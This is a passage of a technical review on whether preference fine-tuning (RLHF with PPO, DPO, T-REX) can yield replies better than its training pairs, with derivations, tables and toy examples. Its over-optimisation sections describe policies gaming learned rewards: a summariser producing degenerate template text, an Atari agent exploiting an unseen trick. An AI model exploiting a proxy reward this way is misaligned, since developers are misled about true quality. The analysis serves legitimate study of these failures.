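# Can preference-based fine-tuning produce replies better than any in its training pairs?

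## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between replies. A judge, human or machine, sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers train the model on thousands of these choices. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate replies it is given. If those replies are mediocre, the model learns to write mediocre replies. Comparisons provide a different kind of information, because people can often tell which of two texts is better without being able to write a good one. Researchers disagree about how much this information can improve a model's replies beyond those in its training data.

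The public dataset of OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries of posts from the forum site Reddit. In one post, somebody who has had a car accident asks about Dutch law. The other driver had priority at the junction, but the poster believes he was driving well over the 50 km/h limit and wants to know how to get his speed investigated. A model wrote the first summary, which misreports the two or three metres the car slid as "2-3m damage" and leaves unclear who was driving too fast. A person wrote the second, which conveys the suspicion of speeding and the wish for an investigation but omits that the other driver had priority, which is why the poster needs an investigation. The worker who judged the pair chose the second.

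A summary better than both would give the priority rule, the suspected speeding and the question in two clear sentences. Can training on pairs like this one, which contain no such summary, lead a model to write one?

### Terms and formulas

The *policy* is the model being trained. For a prompt $x$, it assigns every possible reply $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's adjustable parameters. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model that preference training starts from, usually the product of SFT. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two replies, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser").

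A *reward model* gives any reply a score, $r(x,y)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common way to build one: take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on preference pairs. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

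The left side is the chance that the judge prefers reply 1 to reply 2. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula assumes that a single hidden score underlies all the choices. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call that assumption unreasonable where the data pool the choices of several raters. They still use it for most of their analysis, as do most works on this question.

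Once trained, the reward model can score any text, including replies unlike any the judge saw. The simplest way to use it is *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. Best-of-n can return a reply better than any in the pairs if the model writes such replies often enough for one to appear among the samples and the reward model gives it the highest score. If the model writes a certain kind of reply 1% of the time, a hundred samples have a 63% chance of including at least one.

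Developers can also train the policy to score well. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of replies that the current policy writes to prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own replies. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the replies it was trained on, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement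 learning. PPO repeatedly samples replies from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and changes the policy to make the high-scoring ones more probable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues derived from the objective above a loss that developers can minimise on the pairs directly. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be a reply's probability now, divided by its probability at the start. The loss for a single pair is then

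$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all the pairs. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains on the rejected one. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69 for every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one has a loss of about 0.63. No third reply appears anywhere in the formula. The probabilities of all other replies do change, because the same parameters produce them all, but nothing in the loss steers that change.

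DPO in this form is an *offline method* because it trains only on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand. PPO is an *online method*, which samples replies from the current policy during training and has them scored. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) draws the same contrast. Many authors use "off-policy" and "on-policy" for nearly the same distinction. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses these terms to divide online methods by whether the policy that writes the replies is also the one being trained.

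### Four meanings of "better than the data"

The claim that a model has surpassed its preference data can mean any of the following:

- Better than the chosen reply to that prompt. In the example, this is a summary that beats the human-written one. The bar can be low, since a chosen reply has only had to beat its partner.
- Better than every reply in the dataset. This needs a common scale, such as a test of correctness or a trusted score, because nobody can directly compare a summary of one post with a summary of another.
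- Better than the starting model. Here the comparison is with the average reply of the reference model, and the training pairs do not enter into it at all.
- Beyond what the starting model would ever produce in practice. Here it is not enough that good replies become more frequent. They must be replies that one would not have obtained from the reference model by any realistic amount of sampling.

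The words "in practice" matter in the last of these, because a language model gives almost every string of text some probability above zero. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, offer a usable definition. They take each combination of a partial reply $s$ (together with its prompt) and a next word or word-piece $a$, and measure what share $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ of the policy's output it makes up over a given range of prompts. The policy's "effective support" is the set of combinations above a threshold:

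$$\mathcal{E}_\epsilon(\pi) = \{(s,a) : d^{\pi}(s,a) \geq \epsilon\}$$

Training expands the effective support if it raises the probability of some combination from below $\epsilon$ to above it. Whether this happens depends on the choice of $\epsilon$ and of prompts. For example, if a model writes a certain reply once in ten thousand tries, someone who samples ten replies is unlikely to see it, but someone who samples a million almost certainly will.

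A model can easily be better in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a reference model writes an excellent summary once in twenty tries, and the training pairs contain only poor ones. If training makes the excellent summary the usual output, the model surpasses the chosen replies, the whole dataset and its own earlier average, but it writes nothing that it could not already produce in twenty tries. Conversely, if the chosen replies come from a much stronger model, training may take a weak policy well beyond what it could produce before and still leave its replies worse than those in the data.

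Authors nevertheless often cite evidence for one meaning in support of another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the source of the car-accident pair, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred their trained models' summaries to human-written ones. This result bears on whether a model can beat the human texts among its examples, but it doesn't settle whether the starting model could already write such summaries occasionally. A gain over the starting model is weaker evidence still. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the preference dataset UltraFeedback. The model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 25.3% to 30.9%, while its average score on another, MT-Bench, fell from 8.10 to 7.75. Even the rise doesn't show whether any of the new replies were better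 than the chosen replies in UltraFeedback.

### Fresh samples and fresh labels

Online methods can add two things that a fixed set of pairs lacks, and much of the literature doesn't distinguish between them. A *fresh sample* is a new reply drawn from the policy. A *fresh label* is a new judgment of such a reply by the original source of preferences, such as the people who judged the summaries. A score from a reward model is not a fresh label, because all the model's information about those people's preferences comes from the old pairs.

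Standard PPO keeps its reward model frozen during training, so it has fresh samples but no fresh labels. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) therefore class such methods as "offline model-based RL", meaning reinforcement learning (RL) in which the policy trains against a model learned from fixed data. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and draws fresh samples only to measure the KL divergence from the reference model, so no person or reward model judges those samples.

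| Procedure | Fresh samples | Fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | no | no |
| HyPO | yes, without scores | no |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | yes | no |
| Sampling in rounds, with new human comparisons each time | yes | yes |

A dataset that looks fixed may come from the procedure in the last row. OpenAI's records list the source of the rejected car-accident summary as "sup4_ppo_rm3_kl10", which suggests a policy already trained with PPO against an earlier reward model. Workers then judged that policy's output, so their judgments were fresh labels for it.

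Fresh labels should help because they tell the developers something new about what people prefer. It is harder to explain why fresh samples alone would help. Swamy and colleagues argue from information theory that a reward model can at best preserve the information in the pairs it learned from, and that sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that online and offline training arrive at the same result under idealised conditions, which include perfect optimisation and a reward model able to express exactly the same preferences as the policy. In practice online methods have usually done better, so at least one of these conditions must fail in a way that affects the result.

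### The two positions

One side holds that fixed pairs support only *reweighting*, which shifts probability among replies already in the data or already likely under the reference model. On this view, finding better replies requires *exploration*, in which the model tries replies of unknown quality and learns how good they are. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as a method with fixed data and no exploration, and adds that online methods "can discover new problem-solving strategies". *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), a paper on automated answers to customer reviews, goes further, saying that the usual offline methods "confine the learned policy strictly to offline training data", so that weak data limit the policy. Its proposed remedy loosens this constraint but still keeps the policy within the range of the data.

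Zhao and colleagues make the more careful claim that offline preference training mostly redistributes probability among replies the model could already produce, because the pairs usually consist of such replies. Chosen replies from a much stronger model can add something new. They say much the same of online preference training and most reinforcement learning, which can only improve on what the policy actually samples. If they are right, whether a method is offline or online does not determine whether it reweights existing replies or discovers new ones.

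The other side starts from the fact that a neural network generalises from its training pairs rather than storing them as separate entries. If a model learns from many posts that readers prefer summaries that include the central question, it may include the question in summaries of new posts, and may do so more clearly than any example did. This is *extrapolation*, in which generalising from the pairs makes replies outside the data more probable. Supporters of online methods rely on generalisation too, since a frozen reward model can guide PPO towards a new reply only if its scores are accurate for replies that no judge compared. Both sides therefore need the pairs to carry information about unseen replies, but they disagree about whether a policy can learn that information directly or needs to sample and score replies to use it.

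Song and colleagues tested the idea in a small artificial problem with a single prompt and 100 possible replies. They described each reply by 16 numbers and made its true reward a weighted sum of them. The 10,000 training pairs covered only the first 50 replies, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and an online method with a learned reward model raised the probability of that unseen best reply, while the average log probability of the preferred replies in the data fell. In a second experiment, the researchers used 500 replies, with pairs covering half of them, and removed the numerical descriptions so that learning about one reply revealed nothing about the others. DPO again moved probability to unseen replies, but this time regardless of their quality, and it could favour bad ones over the best.

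The first experiment shows that offline training can raise the probability of a reply better than any in its data. The conditions were favourable, since the true reward had exactly the form that the learner assumed and the 50 covered replies varied enough to determine all 16 weights. The experiment doesn't test whether training can produce replies that the starting model never could, because a uniform reference model over 100 replies already gives the best one a probability of 1%. A language model falls somewhere between the two experiments because its internal representations link some unseen replies to the ones in the pairs. Only experiments on real models can show how reliably those links track quality.

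## Learning from comparisons to surpass the examples, 2017–2022

Researchers tested preference training on simulated robots and Atari games before anyone applied it to chatbots. In these settings, the distance covered or the points scored measures how good a behaviour is, so it is easy to check whether a learner has surpassed its examples.

### Imitation and ranking

Suppose three recordings show a robot covering one, two and three metres. A learner that imitates them will cover between one and three metres, because its training rewards only resemblance to the recordings. If the learner is also told which run in each pair is better, and it is always the longer one, it can infer that the goal is distance. Training for more distance can then take it to four metres or ten. But the learner can infer the wrong goal. If the robot also leaned further forward in each longer run, the learner might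 take leaning to be the goal, and it will then fall over.

Supervised fine-tuning on text has the same limit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* adds that the fine-tuning loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older alternative to direct imitation, infers a reward function from examples and then trains an agent to maximise it. The usual versions look for a reward under which the examples appear nearly optimal, so the result still depends on how good the examples are. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any set of examples perfectly, because it makes all behaviour equally good. A single pair with one example ranked above the other is enough to rule out that reward.

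### New behaviours from fresh comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used no examples at all. Their agents began with random behaviour, and three processes then ran side by side:

- The agent acted in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
- A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip.
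- A neural network refitted its reward predictions to all the comparisons collected so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the summed reward of each clip as its score.

A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. Nobody had demonstrated any of these behaviours or written a reward function for them.

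Here, people compared new samples throughout training. The final backflips were far better than anything in the first comparisons. But once the robot had begun to flip, people were comparing one flip with another, so the reward network never had to score behaviour that was much better than what they had already compared.

The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, so the agent kept producing new behaviour but received no new judgments. In this test, a program labelled each pair by picking the clip with the higher true reward, which ruled out human error. The agents did poorly, sometimes in strange ways. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless identical rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

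### A fixed ranking of poor games

Two years later, Brown, Goo and colleagues had much more success with fixed comparisons in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). For each of eight Atari games, they recorded a partly trained agent 12 times at different stages of its progress and ranked the recordings by true score. Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, so for most games they cut them into 6,000 pairs of short clips, each labelled by the ranking of the full recordings. They hid the on-screen score, fitted a reward network to these pairs, and then trained a new agent against the network with PPO for 50 million frames. They called the method T-REX.

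| Game | Best demonstration | Agent trained by imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, although the figures come from the best of three training runs. When the researchers asked crowd workers to rank the recordings instead, the workers' majority choices matched the true order for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. With recordings of human novices, it beat the best player in three of five games.

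In this design, the ranked recordings were fixed. The new agent's games were fresh samples, but only the frozen reward network scored them. T-REX therefore shows that a learner can surpass every example in its data without new labels, but not whether it could do so without fresh samples.

Christiano and colleagues' agents also had fresh samples and fixed labels in the test that went badly. The range of the data is a likely reason for the different results. Their early comparisons came from agents that could barely play, whereas the 12 recordings followed an agent as it improved, so the ranking contained information about what improvement looks like. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including the reinforcement learning algorithm.

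To test whether the learned reward extrapolated, Brown and colleagues applied it to playthroughs much better than any of the 12 recordings. In five of the eight games, the predicted reward continued to rise with the true score. In Pong, it was higher for longer games whether or not the agent won. It also extrapolated poorly in Q*bert, where the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The agent had found that it could lure an enemy off the edge of the board again and again, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings. The largest gain in the table therefore came in large part from what the agent happened to find while playing, and is weak evidence that the reward was accurate.

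When the best demonstration for the simulated robot Half-Cheetah was a crawl that covered 12.5 units of distance, T-REX produced a similar crawl that covered 46.9. With a better set of demonstrations, the best of which covered 89.9, it reached 143.4, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 199.1. T-REX improved on the gait it was shown but did not turn a crawl into a good run. It failed on the better set of demonstrations for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, covering 7.3 units when the best demonstration covered 54.6.

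Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a condition under which a learner is certain to do better than its demonstrations do on average. Let $J^*$ be the total true reward of the best possible policy and $J_D$ the average for the demonstrations. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features of each state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Success is certain if

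$$J^* - J_D \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the room for improvement. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the features that the trained policy encounters differ from those that the best policy would encounter, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is 200 times the largest error. Poor demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because they leave more room for improvement. However, the largest error may lie in a state that no demonstration visited, where the data cannot reveal it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can also succeed when it fails. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a work on robot learning, likewise notes that in T-REX, an agent trained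 on a fixed learned reward may encounter states absent from the demonstrations.

### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They fine-tuned models to imitate the summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. They then sampled summaries from several models, paid people to compare them, fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained the policy against it with PPO.

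People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. They preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons about 65% of the time, even after a statistical correction for their greater length. On a seven-point scale, 45% of this larger model's summaries received the top mark for overall quality, against 23% of the users' summaries and 20% of those by an imitation-trained model of the same size. However, the users had not written their summaries as examples of good writing, and the researchers could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations for comparison.

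Each PPO run used a frozen reward model, so it produced new samples but received no new labels. Between runs, people judged summaries from the newer policies, and the researchers trained the next reward model on all the labels collected so far. Their breakdown of the final training data shows that about 24,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons included at least one summary from a policy that already used an earlier reward model, through either PPO or best-of-n. The result therefore depended on new labels, collected in large batches, as well as new samples.

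Two further tests measured how well the reward model scored texts outside its training data. In the first, people improved existing summaries with small edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher in 83% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84%. The second test used news articles, which were absent from the training comparisons. The same model agreed with human judges 66.5% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. However, the model favoured longer summaries. When an edit made a summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher less often than people preferred it.

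Another result in the study suggests that much of the gain came from reweighting summaries the starting model could already produce. People judged summaries from a PPO policy and from best-of-n to be similar in quality when their average reward was the same, and best-of-n only selects among the starting model's own summaries.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model that is right about slightly better summaries may be wrong about very unusual ones. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, each with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, human ratings rose and then fell, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. One of the most heavily optimised policies summarised a 28-year-old's wish to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a string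 of question marks, complaints and swear words. It used nearly the same template for other posts. *Over-optimisation* is this stage of training, when the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they defined true quality by the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies to general instructions, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the gold score of its replies.

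The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how quickly quality improves and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation offsets that improvement. By these formulas, the best-of-n gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$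 up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold score mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies according to a small proxy was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. The gold model, a convenient substitute for human judgment, thus shares some of its proxies' weaknesses. Gao and colleagues warn that such similarities could make their results differ from those with real people.

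Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score that a policy could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same ones did not. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since it kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The researchers caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

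The formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new proxy on new labels before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

Four stages would add about $1.4\,\beta d$ to the gold score. The formula also implies that with $k$ stages the peak is $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high, which cannot hold for arbitrarily many stages. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail at some point but did not test its prediction.

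Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the peak depends on the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Because $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only 40% over this range, the returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. The experiments only selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model, and did not test what a trained policy could gain from the same data.

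By the end of 2022, these results supported a two-part explanation of how training could surpass its data. A learned reward stays accurate for some distance beyond the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling finds behaviour that the reward scores highly. The evidence for the first part was fairly direct, since researchers had checked reward models against better games and improved summaries. The second part was largely an assumption, because all of these studies sampled against a reward model trained on comparisons, and none could show what would happen without sampling. In 2023, DPO made it possible to compare training with and without sampling.

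## Training on fixed pairs and where the probability goes, 2023–2025

In practice, DPO often moves probability to replies that appear in no preference pair. Each term of its loss contains only the two replies of one pair, but the loss comes from an objective that covers every reply the reference model could write. The shift first puzzled researchers because even the chosen replies were becoming less likely.

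### From the objective to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from the KL-penalised objective that PPO maximises. For a single prompt, with $\pi(y)$ short for $\pi(y \mid x)$, it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

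$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}\right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all replies do not add up to 1. Let $Z$ be their sum. Dividing by $Z$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

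The last term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled.

Earlier work had already established this result. Rafailov and colleagues' new step was to solve the formula for the reward:

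$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Computing $Z$ for a language model is impractical, because the sum runs over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and the $Z$ term is the same in both, so it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

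This formula links the judge's choices directly to the best policy. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and adjusts $\pi_\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as the reward model's score, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward.

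### What the optimum reweights

The formula for $\pi^*$ contains the reference model and the reward but no dataset. For any two replies,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

whether or not either of them occurs in a pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of one point in reward multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. Suppose the reference model writes a certain reply once in ten thousand tries, and its reward is one point higher than that of every other reply. The best policy then writes it 69% of the time. Reweighting a reference model can therefore make a reply usual that few people would ever have obtained by sampling. Only replies with a probability of exactly zero stay out of reach.

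PPO maximises the same objective, so with the same reward it has the same optimum. Both methods aim to reweight all the replies the reference model could write, not only those in the dataset.

Training does not necessarily reach this optimum. The formula requires the reward of every possible reply, but the pairs give direct information only about the replies they contain. Song and colleagues point out that DPO matches reinforcement learning exactly only if its implicit reward is right for all replies. Supervised learning can at best guarantee accuracy on replies like those in the data, and their theorems on coverage start from this limitation. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises beyond its training distribution.

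The derivation also assumes that the data show how often each reply wins. Many public datasets record only one judgment per pair, so the chosen reply always wins in the data. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the policies that minimise the loss in this case do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. The loss keeps falling as the rejected reply's probability approaches zero. Policies trained with DPO may still resemble their reference models in practice, but Hu and colleagues attribute this to implicit constraints in training, such as stopping early.

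Hu and colleagues also examined prompts on which the reference model is already good. Suppose it produces the better of two replies 73.1% of the time and the other 26.9%, and judges prefer them in the same proportions. DPO with $\beta = 1$ raises the better reply's share to 88%. Hu and colleagues count this as damage because they define the best policy as one whose proportions match the judges' preferences, but developers who want the better reply as often as possible would count it as an improvement.

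### An example with three replies

A small example shows what DPO does with a reply that appears in none of its training pairs. The reference model gives replies A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so C is the best. The pairs compare only A with B, and B wins 73.1% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a reward difference of 1.

First, suppose each reply has a score that can change independently, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. All scores start at zero. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between B's score and A's, and it is lowest when $\beta$ times this gap equals 1. Each training step raises B's score by as much as it lowers A's, so with $\beta = 1$, A ends at −½ and B at ½, while C stays at zero.

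Now suppose the replies share two features, with values (1, 0) for A, (½, ½) for B and (0, 1) for C. Song and colleagues use the same features in an example with different rewards. A could be a vague summary, C a very specific one and B something in between. A reply's score is a weighted sum of its two values, and training can adjust only the weights. B's score is therefore always halfway between those of A and C, so if training puts B one point above A, it also puts C one point above B.

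| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Free scores, $\beta = 1$ | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 |
| Free scores, $\beta = 0.1$ | below 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Shared features, $\beta = 1$ | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Shared features, $\beta = 0.1$ | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

With free scores, training makes B more likely and C less likely, although C is better. The loss would be equally low if C had almost all the probability or almost none, as long as the ratio of B's probability to A's stayed the same. C ends at a probability of 0.307 only because all the scores started equal and training never changed C's.

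With shared features, the policy shifts probability to C, which appears in no pair. The chosen reply B becomes less likely than before training, even though it won most of its comparisons. This is correct, because at $\beta = 1$ the probabilities exactly match those of the ideal policy $\pi^*$. The average true reward rises from 1.00 to 1.58.

Suppose instead that C has a true reward of −5 because it is so specific that it invents details. The pairs do not include C, so the training data, the loss and the final policy do not change. The policy still writes C 66.5% of the time, but training now lowers the average true reward from −1.33 to −3.08.

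Sampling online and scoring the samples with a frozen reward model does not prevent this. A reward model with the same two features, trained on the same pairs, also scores C one point above B. PPO would sample C and make it more likely because of its high score, and PPO's optimum is the same distribution that DPO reaches. Developers could see from fresh samples that the policy now writes C, but they would need a fresh label to learn that C is bad. Even training on fresh labels could not make B the most likely reply, because with these features B's score is always halfway between the other two.

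Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, state a condition under which this kind of extrapolation is safe. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the error in the learned reward of a reply, measured relative to its average over the data. For some constant $\kappa$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\Delta(y)^2\big] \;\le\; \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[\Delta(y)^2\big]$$

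The condition requires that small errors on the data imply small errors on the replies the best policy writes. For a policy that always writes C, the shared features satisfy it with $\kappa = 9$, even though C never occurs in the data. If the learned gap between A and B is off by some amount, the gap between A and C is off by twice as much. With free scores, no value of $\kappa$ is large enough, because the score of C can be wrong by any amount even when the scores of A and B are exactly right.

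Besides this condition, Agarwal and colleagues assume that some available policy fits the judges' preferences on all replies. That assumption fails if C is terrible, because no choice of the two weights can put B above both A and C. The problem can't be detected from the pairs, because the weights fit every comparison between A and B.

### The same contrast with hundreds of replies

Song and colleagues' simulation with 100 replies resembles the version with shared features. The unseen best reply gained probability, while the preferred replies in the data lost it. Song and colleagues conclude that such a loss is desirable when the data contain only mediocre replies and the features support correct generalisation.

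In their simulation with 500 unrelated replies, the average probability of the uncovered replies rose during DPO, whereas the uncovered reply in the three-reply example with free scores lost probability. The loss allows both outcomes because it constrains only the ratios between the compared replies. The difference must therefore come from other details, such as how the policy computes its probabilities and which optimiser adjusts them.

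### Why chosen replies become less likely

Language models trained with DPO often show the same fall. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trace the observation in *3D-Properties* to training logs that Eric Mitchell, a co-inventor of DPO, put online in 2023. Pal and colleagues reported the fall in early 2024 in a paper known as *Smaug*. According to Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Pal and colleagues suspected that it was caused by pairs whose two replies differ in only a few words. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven works that describe the effect.

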